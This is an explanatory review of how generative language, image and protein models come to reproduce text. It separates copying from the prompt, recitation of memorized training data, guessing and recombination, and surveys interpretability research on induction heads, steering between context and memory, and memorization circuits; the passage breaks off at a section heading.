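# Telling copying apart from generation inside generative models

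## Four ways a model can arrive at the same output

A generative model is a computer program trained on a very large collection of examples to produce text, pictures or other media. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on generative models of language, and Stable Diffusion is a generative model of images. Most output resembles the training examples only loosely, but some matches an example word for word, or nearly pixel for pixel, and then it matters how the match came about. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) count more than a hundred pending lawsuits over generative AI and copyright, and a growing number of them concern output that resembles a protected work. The same question arises when a model prints someone's private details, or answers an exam question that was in its training data.

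A match can have several causes, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of how the models work.

### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A separate rule then picks a token, the program appends it to the text, and the computation repeats. The rule may always take the most likely token (greedy decoding) or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities (sampling). With sampling, the same prompt can produce different answers.

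The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers, dozens of them in a large model. Each layer adds something to those numbers. The running total is the model's internal state at that position, called the hidden state or residual stream. Attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers make these additions. An attention head compares the current position with earlier ones, gives each a weight, and brings over information from those with high weights. An MLP layer works on one position at a time and transforms the information already there. Only attention moves information between positions, so anything a model copies from its prompt must pass through attention heads. After the last layer, the model turns the final state into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula converts them into probabilities.

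Two words from this account recur in everything that follows. The weights are the billions of numbers that training sets and that stay fixed afterwards. Activations are the temporary numbers that the model computes for one particular prompt. (Attention weights, despite the name, are activations.)

The probability of a whole continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(y₁ … yₙ | prompt) = P(y₁ | prompt) × P(y₂ | prompt, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | prompt, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

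The probability of a passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks fast as the passage gets longer. If every token in a fifty-token passage has probability 0.99, the model produces the passage about 60% of the time. If every token has probability 0.5, it does so less than once in a hundred trillion attempts. So when a model reliably produces a long passage word for word, chance is a poor explanation, and something has pushed nearly every token's probability close to 1.

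### How a diffusion model produces an image

Most image generators are instead diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. In training, developers add random noise to pictures, from a small amount up to pure static, and the model learns to remove it. To generate a picture, the model starts from static and removes a little noise at each of many steps. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (Pham, 2026) describes this as the noising process run backwards. A text encoder turns the user's prompt into lists of numbers, which attention layers inside the denoising network use to steer each step. Different starting static normally leads to a different picture, even with the same prompt.

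### The four routes

*Input copying* is output that the model takes from text or images in the prompt. *Recitation* is output that reproduces a specific training example, using information about it stored in the weights. *Guessing* is output that reproduces a sequence the model has not stored but can predict from its context. *Recombination* is output that combines pieces of many training examples and, as a whole, matches none of them. Usage varies. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, for instance, reserve "recitation" for text that occurs many times in the training data, and their "reconstruction" is close to guessing.

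The opening of Lincoln's Gettysburg Address can come out of a model by any of the first three routes, at least in part.

If a user pastes the speech into the prompt and asks the model to repeat it, the model will do so, just as it would repeat a shopping list written that morning. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, tried this "repeat after me" request on OLMo 2 32B Instruct, an open model with public training data. They used 3,000 passages from the training data and 3,000 from outside it, and the model repeated both sets equally often, so repeating a passage on request doesn't indicate whether the weights contain it.

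Now suppose the prompt contains only the first eight words. *STRIDE* (2026), a paper on tracing outputs to training data, describes this case for a smaller OLMo model. Given "Four score and seven years ago, our fathers", the model continued with the lines about the new nation conceived in liberty and the great civil war. Eight words do not determine the next forty, so the missing information had to come from the weights, which makes this recitation.

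A model cannot guess the whole speech, but it can guess parts of it. Near the end, Lincoln speaks of "government of the people, by the people, for the people." An attention head could copy the final "people" from a few words earlier, or the weights could supply it as part of a famous phrase. A model that had never seen the speech could also guess it, because the rhythm makes few other words plausible. The word is the same in all three cases, so the output alone doesn't show which process produced it.

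Longer passages can be guessable from end to end. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) lists sequences that can be predicted perfectly from context alone, such as runs of consecutive dates and tables of hexadecimal codes. A blog post by the Stanford AI Lab describes a case that is harder to spot. Pythia 6.9B, another open model, completed a list of medical abbreviations exactly as it appeared in the training data, where it occurred only once. That exposure wasn't necessary, since a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before training reached the list, produced the same words. A model with enough medical vocabulary could guess the list because the enzymes in it have standard names and the prompt had already set the format.

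### Memorization, regurgitation, extraction

The first two routes are easy to blur with three technical terms, which Cooper and Grimmelmann (2025), in *The Files Are in the Computer*, define with some care. A model has *memorized* a piece of training data when someone could reconstruct from the model, by any means at all, an exact or near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that specific piece. *Regurgitation* happens when the model outputs such a copy, whatever the user had in mind. *Extraction* is regurgitation that a user brings about on purpose. Memorization is therefore a state of the weights, and the other two are events. (Lemley and Cooper use "regurgitation" only for the unintentional kind, and many machine learning papers say "extraction" for both.)

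A model can memorize a text and never regurgitate it. Cooper and Grimmelmann compare this to Google Books, which holds complete scans but permanently withholds one page in ten from its search results. A language model may simply be very unlikely to produce the text. In tests of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on passages from books, Cooper and colleagues found that a fifty-token continuation with a probability as low as 10⁻²⁷ could still stand out against comparable text from outside the training data. No one will ever sample a continuation that improbable, but its trace in the weights is measurable.

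Regurgitation happens without extraction when a model reproduces training data for a user who wasn't trying to retrieve it. The prompt "Ann Graham Lotz" makes Stable Diffusion return a slightly grainy version of one particular photograph of her from its training set. The researchers who showed this were looking for such a copy, so they extracted it. A parishioner who types the same name because she wants any portrait of her for a newsletter gets the same photograph without extracting it.

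A failed extraction proves less than a successful one. Lemley and Cooper describe trying the same procedure on Llama 3.1 70B with two books. Given a short snippet from the opening of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the model generated the entire book with a 99.2% match. Given the first sentences of Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, which was also in the training data, it produced a fluent story that departed from the book immediately. But the story included the hero's name, James Stark, and his nickname, neither of which was in the prompt, so the model had retained something of the novel. The trial cannot show whether it had retained any of the sentences.

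Cooper and Grimmelmann also hold that regurgitation implies memorization. The Pythia list challenges this, because the model output an exact copy of training text that an earlier version could also produce before training on it. If memorization means only that a copy is recoverable, the earlier version had already memorized a list it had never trained on, which is absurd. The definition has to require that the weights contain information *about that example*. In practice, this means showing that the model assigns the text a higher probability than similar text it never trained on.

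### Why "genuine generation" resists definition

When most people say that a model has created something, they mean recombination. Cooper and Grimmelmann give the example of pictures from the image generator DALL·E 3 that show Darth Vader in a bicycle accident in Telford, an English town. The pictures draw on learned features of Vader and of bicycle accidents, and the training data cannot have included a photograph of the event because the event never happened. The example is convincing mainly because the scene is so absurd. The same argument does not work for an ordinary landscape or a plain paragraph about tax law. To check those for copying, someone would have to search the training data, which is secret for most commercial models.

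Showing that an output is new is harder than showing that it is a copy, because it requires ruling out every possible source rather than finding one. "Source" must also mean something narrower than "training data that affected the output", since all output is affected by training data. Researchers have in effect tried three ways of making this distinction.

The simplest approach is to call an output generated if it has no near match in the training data. *Data-Copying in Generative Models* (Bhattacharjee, Dasgupta and Chaudhuri, 2023) makes this idea precise. Let p be the distribution of real data and q the distribution of the model's outputs. An output copies a training example x if it falls inside a ball B around x for which q(B) ≥ λ·p(B) and p(B) ≤ γ, with λ greater than 1 and γ between 0 and 1. This means the model puts at least λ times as much probability near x as the real distribution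 does, in a region that holds only a small share of the real data. Comparing q with p accounts for the fact that real examples also cluster, so a model that matched the real distribution exactly would have a copying rate of zero. The paper acknowledges that if a generator only applied a colour filter to its training pictures, its outputs would count as original because they lie far from all of those pictures in pixel space.

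A second definition asks for *no dependence on any single example*. The test is to remove the example from the training data, retrain the model, and see whether it still produces the output. This correctly identifies the colour filter as copying, since the filtered picture disappears along with its source, and correctly finds that Pythia had not stored the medical list. But it fails on the Gettysburg Address. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) estimated which training sequences most affected a 52-billion-parameter model's completion of the speech, and the top hundred all contained near-identical passages. Removing any one of them leaves ninety-nine others, so this definition wrongly counts the speech as generated. Removing all the copies together would avoid this, but deciding which texts count as copies requires the first definition again.

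The third possibility is to examine the model's internals and count an output as generated only if the model used *no copying mechanism*. This test would classify the recited speech as copied, however many duplicates it had. But it would also classify an original summary of a news story as copied, because attention heads carry the surnames over from the prompt. The test also requires a complete list of the mechanisms by which models copy, which researchers do not have.

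*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment whose output the definitions classify differently. Liu and colleagues took a recent text of about a thousand characters, made 2,000 damaged versions by replacing tokens with random ones, and trained a model further on the damaged versions only. In the harshest setting they replaced about every second token, so no version shared even a short run of tokens with the original. Even the smallest model they tried, with half a billion parameters, then completed the original word for word. A search for matching runs of words finds no source, so the text is new under the usual version of the first definition. It is also new under the second, because no single damaged version was necessary. Yet the weights plainly held the text, and examining the mechanism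 would presumably show the model retrieving it, although Liu and colleagues did not do this. The third definition fits common sense best here, as the second does for the colour filter and the first does for Lincoln.

It is therefore easier to establish which route produced part of an output than to decide whether the whole output is original.

### What a trace inside the model has to show

A *mechanistic signature* is a measurable pattern in activations, attention or weights that accompanies only one of the routes to an output. If such signatures exist, an investigator could identify the route from the model itself, without searching the training data. A candidate signature has to pass three tests.

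A signal used to identify a route must appear when the model uses that route. To check this, researchers need cases where they already know the route, which is why much of the work uses models with public training data, such as Pythia and OLMo.

It must also be absent when the model does not use the route. Candidates tend to fail here because recited text is usually also fluent and predictable, so a pattern that tracks fluency will appear in every recited passage and in many others. Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, did fairly well on these first two criteria. They trained small classifiers to sort text into guessed, recalled and not memorized using only Pythia's attention weights. Even on the hardest class, the classifiers scored 89 out of 100 on a measure that penalizes both misses and false alarms. This result is only a correlation, so the attention pattern might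 cause the recall or might just reflect how repetitive the text is.

So the third test is intervention, in which changing the pattern must change the output. Researchers have two main tools. *Ablation* switches a component off, for instance by setting an attention head's contribution to zero. *Patching* replaces a component's activity with its activity from another run. Both need a check on unrelated text, because damaging a part that the model needs for all its language will also stop a recitation, without showing where the recited text was stored. An unchanged output is only weak evidence that a component was not involved, since another component may do the same job.

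The Stanford AI Lab used patching on the first sentence of *Harry Potter*, which many models can finish with "thank you very much". The researchers replaced the prompt's hidden states, one at a time, with states from a random other prompt, and checked which recited words changed. The word "thank" depended on the model's internal state at the name "Dursley", around the ninth layer. The word "much" depended only on the "thank" and "very" that the model had just produced, not on the prompt, and any English speaker could have guessed it from those words. Since the model retrieved the first of the four words from storage but came close to guessing the last, a signature that puts one label on a whole passage will be wrong about some of its words.

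## Copying from the prompt

Researchers understand input copying better than any other route, partly because it is easy to isolate. One can give a model a string of random tokens and then start the same string again. The string almost certainly never appeared in the training data, and no rule of language predicts it, so a model that continues it correctly must be copying from the prompt. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) used such strings to define induction heads, the attention heads that carry out this copying.

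### The induction circuit

Suppose a prompt contains token A followed by token B, and later A appears again: [A][B] … [A]. An induction head raises the probability that B comes next. It depends on another head in an earlier layer, and the two work in sequence:

1. The earlier head, called a previous-token head, attends from every position to the one before it and copies that token's identity across. The hidden state at B now includes the information that A came just before.
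2. At the second A, the induction head compares the current token with this information at every earlier position. The match is at B, so the head attends there.
3. The induction head copies B's identity to the current position, which raises B's logit.

Once the model outputs B, the same steps find whatever followed B the first time, so the circuit can reproduce a whole page. It works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred together in training. A one-layer model cannot do this, because its heads can only match the token at each position, and the circuit needs to match the token before that position.

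Real induction heads follow the simple [A][B] … [A] rule only approximately. In a replication that Olsson and colleagues published with their paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research replaced the heads' attention in two-layer models with idealized versions. Exact previous-token attention preserved 99% of the first head's contribution to the model's predictions. The simple rule preserved only about 65% of the induction head's contribution, and letting it match two tokens in a row added another 10 percentage points. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) offers a mathematical reason for such gaps. Unless its attention is extremely sharp, the circuit blends exact matches with looser ones, much as older statistical language models fell back on shorter phrases when a long one was rare.

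### Two scores for finding induction heads

The prefix-matching score measures where a head attends. Olsson and colleagues repeated 25 random tokens four times and averaged the attention that each token gave to the tokens that had followed its earlier occurrences. A shorter sequence shows the arithmetic:

lamp, river, coin, lamp, river, coin

In the sequence "lamp river coin lamp river coin", an induction head at the second "lamp" should attend to the first "river". At the second "river" it should attend to the first "coin", and at the second "coin" to the second "lamp". If a head gives these targets 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 of its attention, its score is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7) / 3 = 0.8. A head that always attends to the preceding token scores 0. A head that always attends two tokens back would score 1 here without matching anything, so testing sequences of several lengths is useful.

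The copying score measures what the head does with the token it attends to. Researchers convert the head's output into changes in logits, subtract the average change and discard anything negative. They then ask how much of the remaining increase goes to the attended token. Suppose the head attends from the second "lamp" to "river" and raises the logit of "river" by 3, "coin" by 0.6 and "lamp" by 0.4. The share for "river" is 3/4, or 0.75. Rescaled to run from −1 to 1, that gives 2 × 0.75 − 1 = 0.5. (The original ratio runs from 0 to 0.5 before rescaling, but the end points mean the same thing.)

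A head must pass both tests, prefix matching and copying, to count as an induction head. In their larger models, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads with high prefix-matching scores but negative copying scores. These heads find the token that followed the current one earlier in the prompt and make it less likely. Even a head that passes both tests may do something other than literal copying on ordinary text. One head in their 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.85 for prefix matching and 0.20 for copying. It copied literally on random tokens, but on a sentence given in English, French and German, it attended to the word to be translated next.

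### What later work has changed

Olsson and colleagues also proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning, by which they meant the improvement in a model's predictions as the preceding text gets longer. In small models built only from attention layers, removing induction heads eliminated almost all of this improvement. For models of up to 13 billion parameters, their evidence was only correlational.

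Later studies support the narrower claim about copying and qualify the broader one. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the effect of switching off every induction head in models of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. On artificial token sequences, the two smaller models fell to chance, while the largest got much worse but stayed above chance. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports top prefix-matching scores between 0.87 and 0.98 in eight small open models, where a random head would score about 0.011. But in the smallest Pythia model, removing the top induction head harmed copying less than removing the MLP block in the same layer. A high score therefore shows that a head takes part in copying, but not that it copies on its own. *How Depth Growth and Looping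 Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) finds that function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task, matter more than induction heads when a model picks up a new task from a few examples.

Copying from the prompt is also distinct from memorizing text during training. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained models on mostly unique text, with a small portion repeated many times. With 3% repeated text, at the most harmful number of repeats, the models copied a paragraph of *Harry Potter* about as well as normal models a third of their size. Their general performance fell much less, to that of a model about 15% smaller. The damage peaked around the point where the models had memorized the repeated text, which suggests that memorizing text can interfere with learning to copy from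 the prompt.

### Copying words and copying meanings

A model can also copy what a passage means without copying its tokens. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found that heads they call concept induction heads, which copy whole words or names, work in parallel with the token-level induction heads.

To find these heads, Feucht and colleagues used patching on four open models with seven to eight billion parameters. Their prompts repeated a random string followed by a word that spans several tokens, such as "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". They corrupted a version of each prompt by replacing the first copy with other tokens, so there was nothing to copy. They then moved one head's activity from the intact run into the corrupted run, at the position just before the word begins, and measured how much this raised the probability of "ax",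 the word's second token. A head that raises this probability must be carrying information about more than the next token. To find token-level heads, they used random tokens throughout and measured the probability of the next token instead.

The two rankings had little overlap. In Llama 2 7B, token heads mostly attended to the next token, and concept heads to the end of the next word.

Feucht and colleagues then removed the top heads of each kind and asked the models to complete word lists. Without concept heads, the models got worse at translations, synonyms and antonyms but could still copy verbatim. Without token heads, they could no longer copy nonsense strings but could still translate, though this result was less clear for Pythia. The models could still copy ordinary English words after either removal, because either kind of head was enough.

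With 32 token heads removed, Llama 2 7B began to paraphrase sentences it was supposed to copy. It dropped the phrase "not without pleasure" from one sentence, changed "comments to his lines" to "comments on his lines", and rearranged the ending. Llama 3 8B, given a four-line Python loop to copy, wrote a one-line expression that did the same thing.

This makes a signature of input copying harder to define. A detector that monitors only token heads will miss copying by meaning, as will a search for matching words.

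### Repeats in proteins

The same mechanism appears in models that have never processed human language. Protein language models train on chains of amino acids, which biologists write as strings of letters. Many learn by filling in hidden letters from the context on both sides. Natural proteins often contain repeated segments, some identical and others changed by mutation.

*Induction Meets Biology* (Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues, 2026) studied how two protein language models, ESM-3 and ESM-C, fill in a hidden letter in a protein sequence when the segment containing it has a second copy elsewhere in the sequence. Both models were right at least 99% of the time when the copies were identical. Their accuracy was about 79% when the copies differed in up to half their positions and the hidden letter was next to a mutation.

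Copying between protein repeats has three stages. In early layers, some heads attend to positions a fixed distance away, and some neurons respond to groups of chemically similar amino acids. In the middle layers, induction heads attend to the matching position in the other copy and copy its letter. MLP neurons then refine the prediction. Of the 149 heads in ESM-3 that consistently mattered for approximate repeats, only seven were induction heads. The components that handled approximate repeats also handled exact ones, but not the other way round. Exact copying therefore looks like a special case of a more flexible matching process, which fits the language results.

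Copying causes a practical problem for biologists, who use the probability that a model gives to a protein as a measure of fitness, meaning how well the protein is likely to work. Kantroo, Wagner and Machta (2025), in *In-Context Learning can distort the relationship between sequence likelihoods and biological fitness*, noticed that many of the best-scoring proteins were full of repeats. They joined each of 1,000 protein segments to a copy of itself and gave the results to the model ESM2. Its perplexity, a measure of uncertainty, fell to about 1, the value for complete certainty. The same happened with random strings of amino acids, so even a meaningless sequence can score very well if it is repeated.

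They changed the input to find the source of the effect. The model became uncertain again when they hid the matching letter in the second copy as well, but not when they hid a different letter there. They also replaced the matching letter with an unsuitable one. In one segment, the model on its own favored large, water-repelling amino acids such as tryptophan, but when the second copy contained the electrically charged lysine at that position, the model predicted lysine with near certainty. Thousands of other segments showed the same tendency.

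The effect depends on the architecture. The predictions of a model built from convolutions, which combine information from nearby positions, became certain only when the repeated unit was shorter than about 70 amino acids. The predictions of a model based on the Mamba architecture never became fully certain, even with 32 repeats of a very short unit.

### Switching between the prompt and the weights

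In the lysine test, the prompt contradicts what the model has stored in its weights, and the model follows the prompt. In *To Copy or Not to Copy*, Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) tried to control the outcome of such conflicts in language models.

They started with facts such as the location of Elkhorn Ridge, which is in Antarctica. For each fact they wrote one sentence that gave a false answer (Elkhorn Ridge is in the Americas) and one that mentioned the false answer in an irrelevant setting (seeds popular with gardeners in the Americas). They collected 7,642 data points covering 27 kinds of fact, and averaged the models' hidden states separately for the irrelevant and the relevant sentences. The difference between the averages is a steering vector, v. Adding it to a hidden state h during a new run gives

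h′ = h + αv

A positive α pushes the model towards treating the sentence as irrelevant and answering from its weights. A negative α pushes it towards copying.

In the first test, the prompt stated a false answer authoritatively, and the unsteered models almost never gave the true one. When steered with α = 30 in an early layer, Gemma 2 2B gave the true answer to 66% of the factual questions from PopQA. T5Gemma 2B reached 74%, and the smaller OLMo 2 1B reached 25%. In the reverse test, the prompt mentioned the false answer only vaguely, so the models normally ignored it. With α = −3, they copied it in up to 34%, 46% and 15% of cases, respectively.

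In the paper's subtitle, copying is "easier" to induce than recall in terms of the intervention required. These percentages don't contradict that, because the tests used different prompts and their success rates are not directly comparable. Copying needed an intervention only a tenth as strong, which worked at the subject of the question, at the false answer or at the last token, and barely affected fluency. Recall returned only when the researchers steered at the false answer, and the text became much less natural.

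Farahani and colleagues explain the asymmetry through attention. The vector can induce copying just by strengthening attention to a word already in the prompt. To restore recall, it has to undo the attention already on the false answer, and then the weaker signal from the weights has to determine the output. By the last token, the model has already taken up the prompt's answer. Steering there made copying less common without restoring the true answer.

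That explanation fits the attention measurements, but the set-up may exaggerate the effect. In every run, the researchers instructed the models to copy the answer from the context if it was there, and to use internal knowledge only if it wasn't. The answers were also only a few words long. The balance could be different in a long recitation, where each recited word helps to cue the next.

### Making copying a separate operation

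In an ordinary model, researchers have to infer copying from attention and interventions. In *Copy-Paste Language Models*, Godey and Artzi (2026) built models of up to 1.7 billion parameters with a separate output for copying. They mainly aimed to improve training, and their models learned faster than ordinary ones.

The usual output layer gives each token v a probability p_LM(v). A second component, the copy head, spreads its probability over *positions* in the context. Adding up the positions that hold the same token gives p_copy(v). The model then mixes the two:

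p(v) = (1 − λ) · p_LM(v) + λ · p_copy(v), where λ = c(1 − s)

Here c is the probability of a special copy token, which opens the copying path, and s is the probability that the copy head finds nothing suitable and the model falls back to ordinary generation. The model learns when to copy through ordinary next-token prediction, without labels for copied tokens.

With this formula, we can directly calculate how much of a token's probability came through the copy head, which we can't do for an ordinary model. If λ is 0.6, p_copy(v) is 0.9 and p_LM(v) is 0.3, the total probability is 0.12 + 0.54 = 0.66. The copy head supplied 0.54, or 82% of the total.

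A low value of λ does not rule out copying, because the rest of the network can copy too. Godey and Artzi counted four induction heads in their models on a short repeated random string, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models, and those four can still copy.

A high value can mislead in the opposite way, because the copy head can point to any earlier occurrence of a word. Godey and Artzi estimate that about 60% of the tokens in a popular training collection already appear earlier in the same context. The network that chooses the position has also learned from the training data, so in principle it could reproduce a memorized sentence by pointing to its words one at a time, wherever they occur in a long prompt.

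One of their experiments comes closer to a guarantee. They hid a set of documents from every part of the network except the copy head while the models answered questions, so any word taken from the documents had to pass through that head. The head might still select a word that the weights would have supplied anyway. With five distracting documents in the set, the models kept 90–97% of their accuracy.

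### Half a song

Suppose a user pastes in the first verse, chorus and second verse of a well-known song. The model continues with the chorus and then the real third verse, which was not in the prompt.

The model could be copying the chorus from the prompt, since the induction heads have an exact match to follow from the second word onward. If the weights also contain the song, the model could produce the same words from memory. Removing the token heads might leave the chorus intact, either because the concept heads took over or because the weights supplied it. If the chorus breaks down, those heads were necessary in that run, but the weights may still contain every line, as they may when a model follows a "repeat after me" prompt.

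The protein experiments suggest a better test, which is to change an unusual word in the pasted chorus and run the model again. If the new output contains the changed word, the model is following the prompt. If it restores the original word, that word came from the weights. This only shows which source the model follows when the two differ. In the original run they matched, so both may have contributed.

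Trained detectors have the same problem. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) describes classifiers that use hidden states to tell whether a name came from the prompt or from the weights. The researchers removed names from the prompt if the model could recall them unaided, and left them visible if it could not. The training examples therefore include no text that is both memorized and visible, as the chorus is. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) compares models' internal activity on documents inside and outside their training data. It finds differences on average, but acknowledges that these cannot show whether any single output relied on the prompt or on memory.

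The third verse is easier in one respect, because most of its lines have no source in the prompt. The copying heads will still be active, since verses share names, rhymes and opening phrases, but their activity predicts the output imperfectly. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) tests a copying rule on novels. The rule looks at the place where certain heads attend and copies whatever followed the current word there. It predicted the next token correctly 47% of the time when it applied to a fifth of positions, and 62% when it applied to a tenth.

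If a line lacks the copying signature, the model could have recited it, guessed it or made it up. Telling these apart takes evidence about the weights or the training data. *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* (2025) uses the training data to give each token separate memorization scores for the words just before it, the prompt and the earlier output, based on how the token occurs with each of them in the training text. Several scores can be high at once, which suits the third verse, where the pasted lyrics identify the song to continue and the weights supply the words.

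The third verse may also repeat one of its own lines. The line comes from the weights the first time, but induction heads can copy the repeat from the model's own output. A per-token signature would then correctly indicate copying from the context, even though the user never supplied the line. To find where it came from, an investigator would have to trace the copy back to the line's first appearance and test the tokens there.

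## Reciting stored text and guessing predictable text

When a model continues past the end of the pasted lyrics and produces the real third verse, it has to draw on its weights. It may have stored the whole verse, or it may have stored only a few distinctive words and predicted the rest from rhyme and grammar.

### The first searches for stored text

Early work on recitation looked for a dedicated part of the model that someone could watch or remove. Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, searched GPT-Neo 125M, a small open model trained on a public text collection called the Pile. They gave it the first 50 tokens of each of 13,450 passages from the Pile and let it continue with greedy decoding. It produced the next 50 tokens exactly for 442 passages. The comparison group was 12,422 others where it went wrong after at most ten tokens.

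They then replaced the tokens of each prompt with random ones, one at a time. A single change could disrupt a recitation even when it wasn't near the end of the prompt. In a newsletter sign-up notice, replacing the word "email", about twenty tokens before the end of the prompt, cut the match from 50 tokens to 5. After such a change, the model usually continued in fluent text, but not in the original words. On average, though, changing a token disrupted recited passages less than other continuations.

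One attention head in the second layer attended mostly to the rarest tokens in the prompt, with a correlation of −0.97 between its attention and a token's frequency. Stoehr and colleagues suggested that the model might combine a passage's rare words into a kind of signature and use it to look up the rest of the passage.

Heads like this, which attend to rare words, also occur in translation models, so attention to rare words isn't enough by itself to identify recitation. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) had already found one in the first layer of several such models. In models trained on film subtitles, it pointed to the rarest word in 66% of the sentences that contained an uncommon word.

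In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) used a stricter comparison. They continued training two copies of a Pythia checkpoint on almost the same data, but only one copy was trained on new passages from web pages published after the Pile was compiled. Any difference between the copies should therefore come from those passages.

They also trained models on the same passages with the tokens shuffled. In most cases, the models memorized shorter stretches of the shuffled passages. If a model only needed rare words to look a passage up, the shuffled passages should have been just as easy to memorize, because they contain the same words. Later checkpoints, which were better at language in general, memorized longer stretches of both the original and the shuffled passages.

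Huang and colleagues then used patching, as the Stanford AI Lab did on *Harry Potter*, to find which recited tokens depended on the prompt. Fewer tokens depended on it as the recitation went on. Many of those that didn't depended on nearby grammar instead. For example, a closing parenthesis depended on the opening one, and an object depended on its verb.

The copy of the model that had never seen the passages still predicted about a quarter of the memorized tokens correctly. For the remaining tokens, the researchers transferred hidden states into it from the copy that had seen the passages. With the right transfer, the unexposed copy could produce the next one or two memorized tokens, but almost never four. In most layers, more than half of the successful transfers still worked when the unexposed copy processed the transferred state with its own attention or MLP weights. Much of the machinery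 that produced the memorized words was therefore already there for ordinary text. In a few low layers the share was only about 30%, so those layers probably hold some of the stored information.

This account also changes what it means to delete a passage from a model. Stoehr and colleagues had stopped GPT-Neo's recitations by adjusting only the 0.1% of its weights that seemed most involved in recitation. When Huang and colleagues repeated this and a related method, the original prompts still produced the full 50 tokens for 22% of the passages. When they tried many slight variants of each prompt, at least one variant did so for 56%. The methods had mostly stopped the original prompts from triggering recitation, but similar prompts often still could.

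### Starting a recitation and continuing one

If a model stores only part of a passage and fills in the rest, starting to recite it may involve different components from continuing. *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (Lasy, Knees and Woltran, 2025) tested this on GPT-Neo 125M. A circuit is a small set of connections inside a model that accounts for most of its behaviour on one task. Each connection, or edge, carries the output of one component, such as an attention head, to a later one. GPT-Neo 125M has about 32,500 edges.

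The researchers began with roughly 16 million passages from the Wikipedia part of the Pile and kept the 4,047 for which the model reproduced all of the next 50 tokens when given a 50-token prompt. They then shortened each prompt until the model stopped following the memorized text, which they detected using a threshold of 0.3 on BLEU, a score for how many short word sequences two texts share. At this *divergence point*, the model is one token away from reciting.

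One shortened prompt describes a South Korean fencer. The memorized article ends the sentence there, with a full stop, but the model prefers to continue with "who". From such cases Lasy and colleagues built two sets of paired prompts:

- To study how a recitation *starts*, they paired the fencer with a similar sentence about a sprinter. The model had not memorized the sprinter's article, but it did predict a full stop after that sentence.
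- To study how a recitation *continues*, they used the same prompt twice with different next tokens. After "is a Polish weightlifter." the model went on with the memorized "He". After "is a Polish weightlifter who" it went on with "competed".

They next estimated how much swapping each edge's activity between the two runs would change the output. They then looked for the smallest set of edges that reproduced at least 85% of the effect of swapping all of them, and called the share reproduced "faithfulness". For starting, 141 edges gave a faithfulness of 0.95, and for continuing, 14 edges gave 0.98. Random sets of edges scored close to zero.

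The circuits did not work equally well on each other's task. When the researchers disrupted the 141-edge starting circuit in the middle of a recitation, the memorized token was the model's top choice in only 13% of cases, down from 97%. That is as large a drop as swapping every edge produced. The 14-edge continuing circuit did much worse at starting. Normally the memorized token's logit was 1.36 below that of the token the model preferred. Swapping every edge put it 4.32 above, and swapping the 14 edges put it 0.98 above. Its faithfulness was therefore

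(0.98 + 1.36) / (4.32 + 1.36) = 0.41

Even this overstates the result, because the memorized token's logit fell from 11.7 to 8.7. The swap closed the gap only by lowering the other token's logit more.

This asymmetry probably arises because continuing a memorized passage is easier than starting one. Once the first memorized token is in place, the context already points towards the rest of the passage. To start, the model has to choose a token that it would otherwise rank lower. Lasy and colleagues suggest that a small circuit controls when the model recites, while the stored text is spread through the model. This would also explain why they could easily stop recitations, even though Stoehr and colleagues had found memorized passages hard to disrupt.

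They also tried the circuits on other parts of the Pile, using only the continuing task. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the memorized token was the model's top prediction. "Stopping" means disrupting a circuit while the model recites, and "restoring" means repairing it after the model has departed from the memorized text.

| Text | Reciting normally | Stopping, 141 edges | Stopping, 14 edges | Off the path | Restoring, 141 edges | Restoring, 14 edges |
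|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub code | 78 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 50 | 31 |
| Enron emails | 86 | 3 | 20 | 20 | 52 | 23 |
| Common Crawl web pages | 91 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 47 | 24 |

Swapping the edges in either circuit stopped recitation of code, emails and web pages almost as well as swapping every edge would. The circuits only partly restored recitation, with the 141-edge circuit bringing back about half of the memorized tokens and the 14-edge circuit a quarter to a third. Stopping recitation may transfer better simply because there are many ways to make a model output something else.

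These circuits may not be specific to memorized text. In the starting task, the activity that makes the model end the fencer's sentence comes from a sentence it had *not* memorized, so the circuit might choose between a full stop and "who" in any short biography. The circuits also failed when Lasy and colleagues replaced activity with zeros or averages instead of activity from the paired prompt. They expected this, since such replacements put the model in unfamiliar states, but the findings therefore depend heavily on how they built the pairs. They also used a fast approximation to patching and tested only one small model.

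### When memorization forms during training

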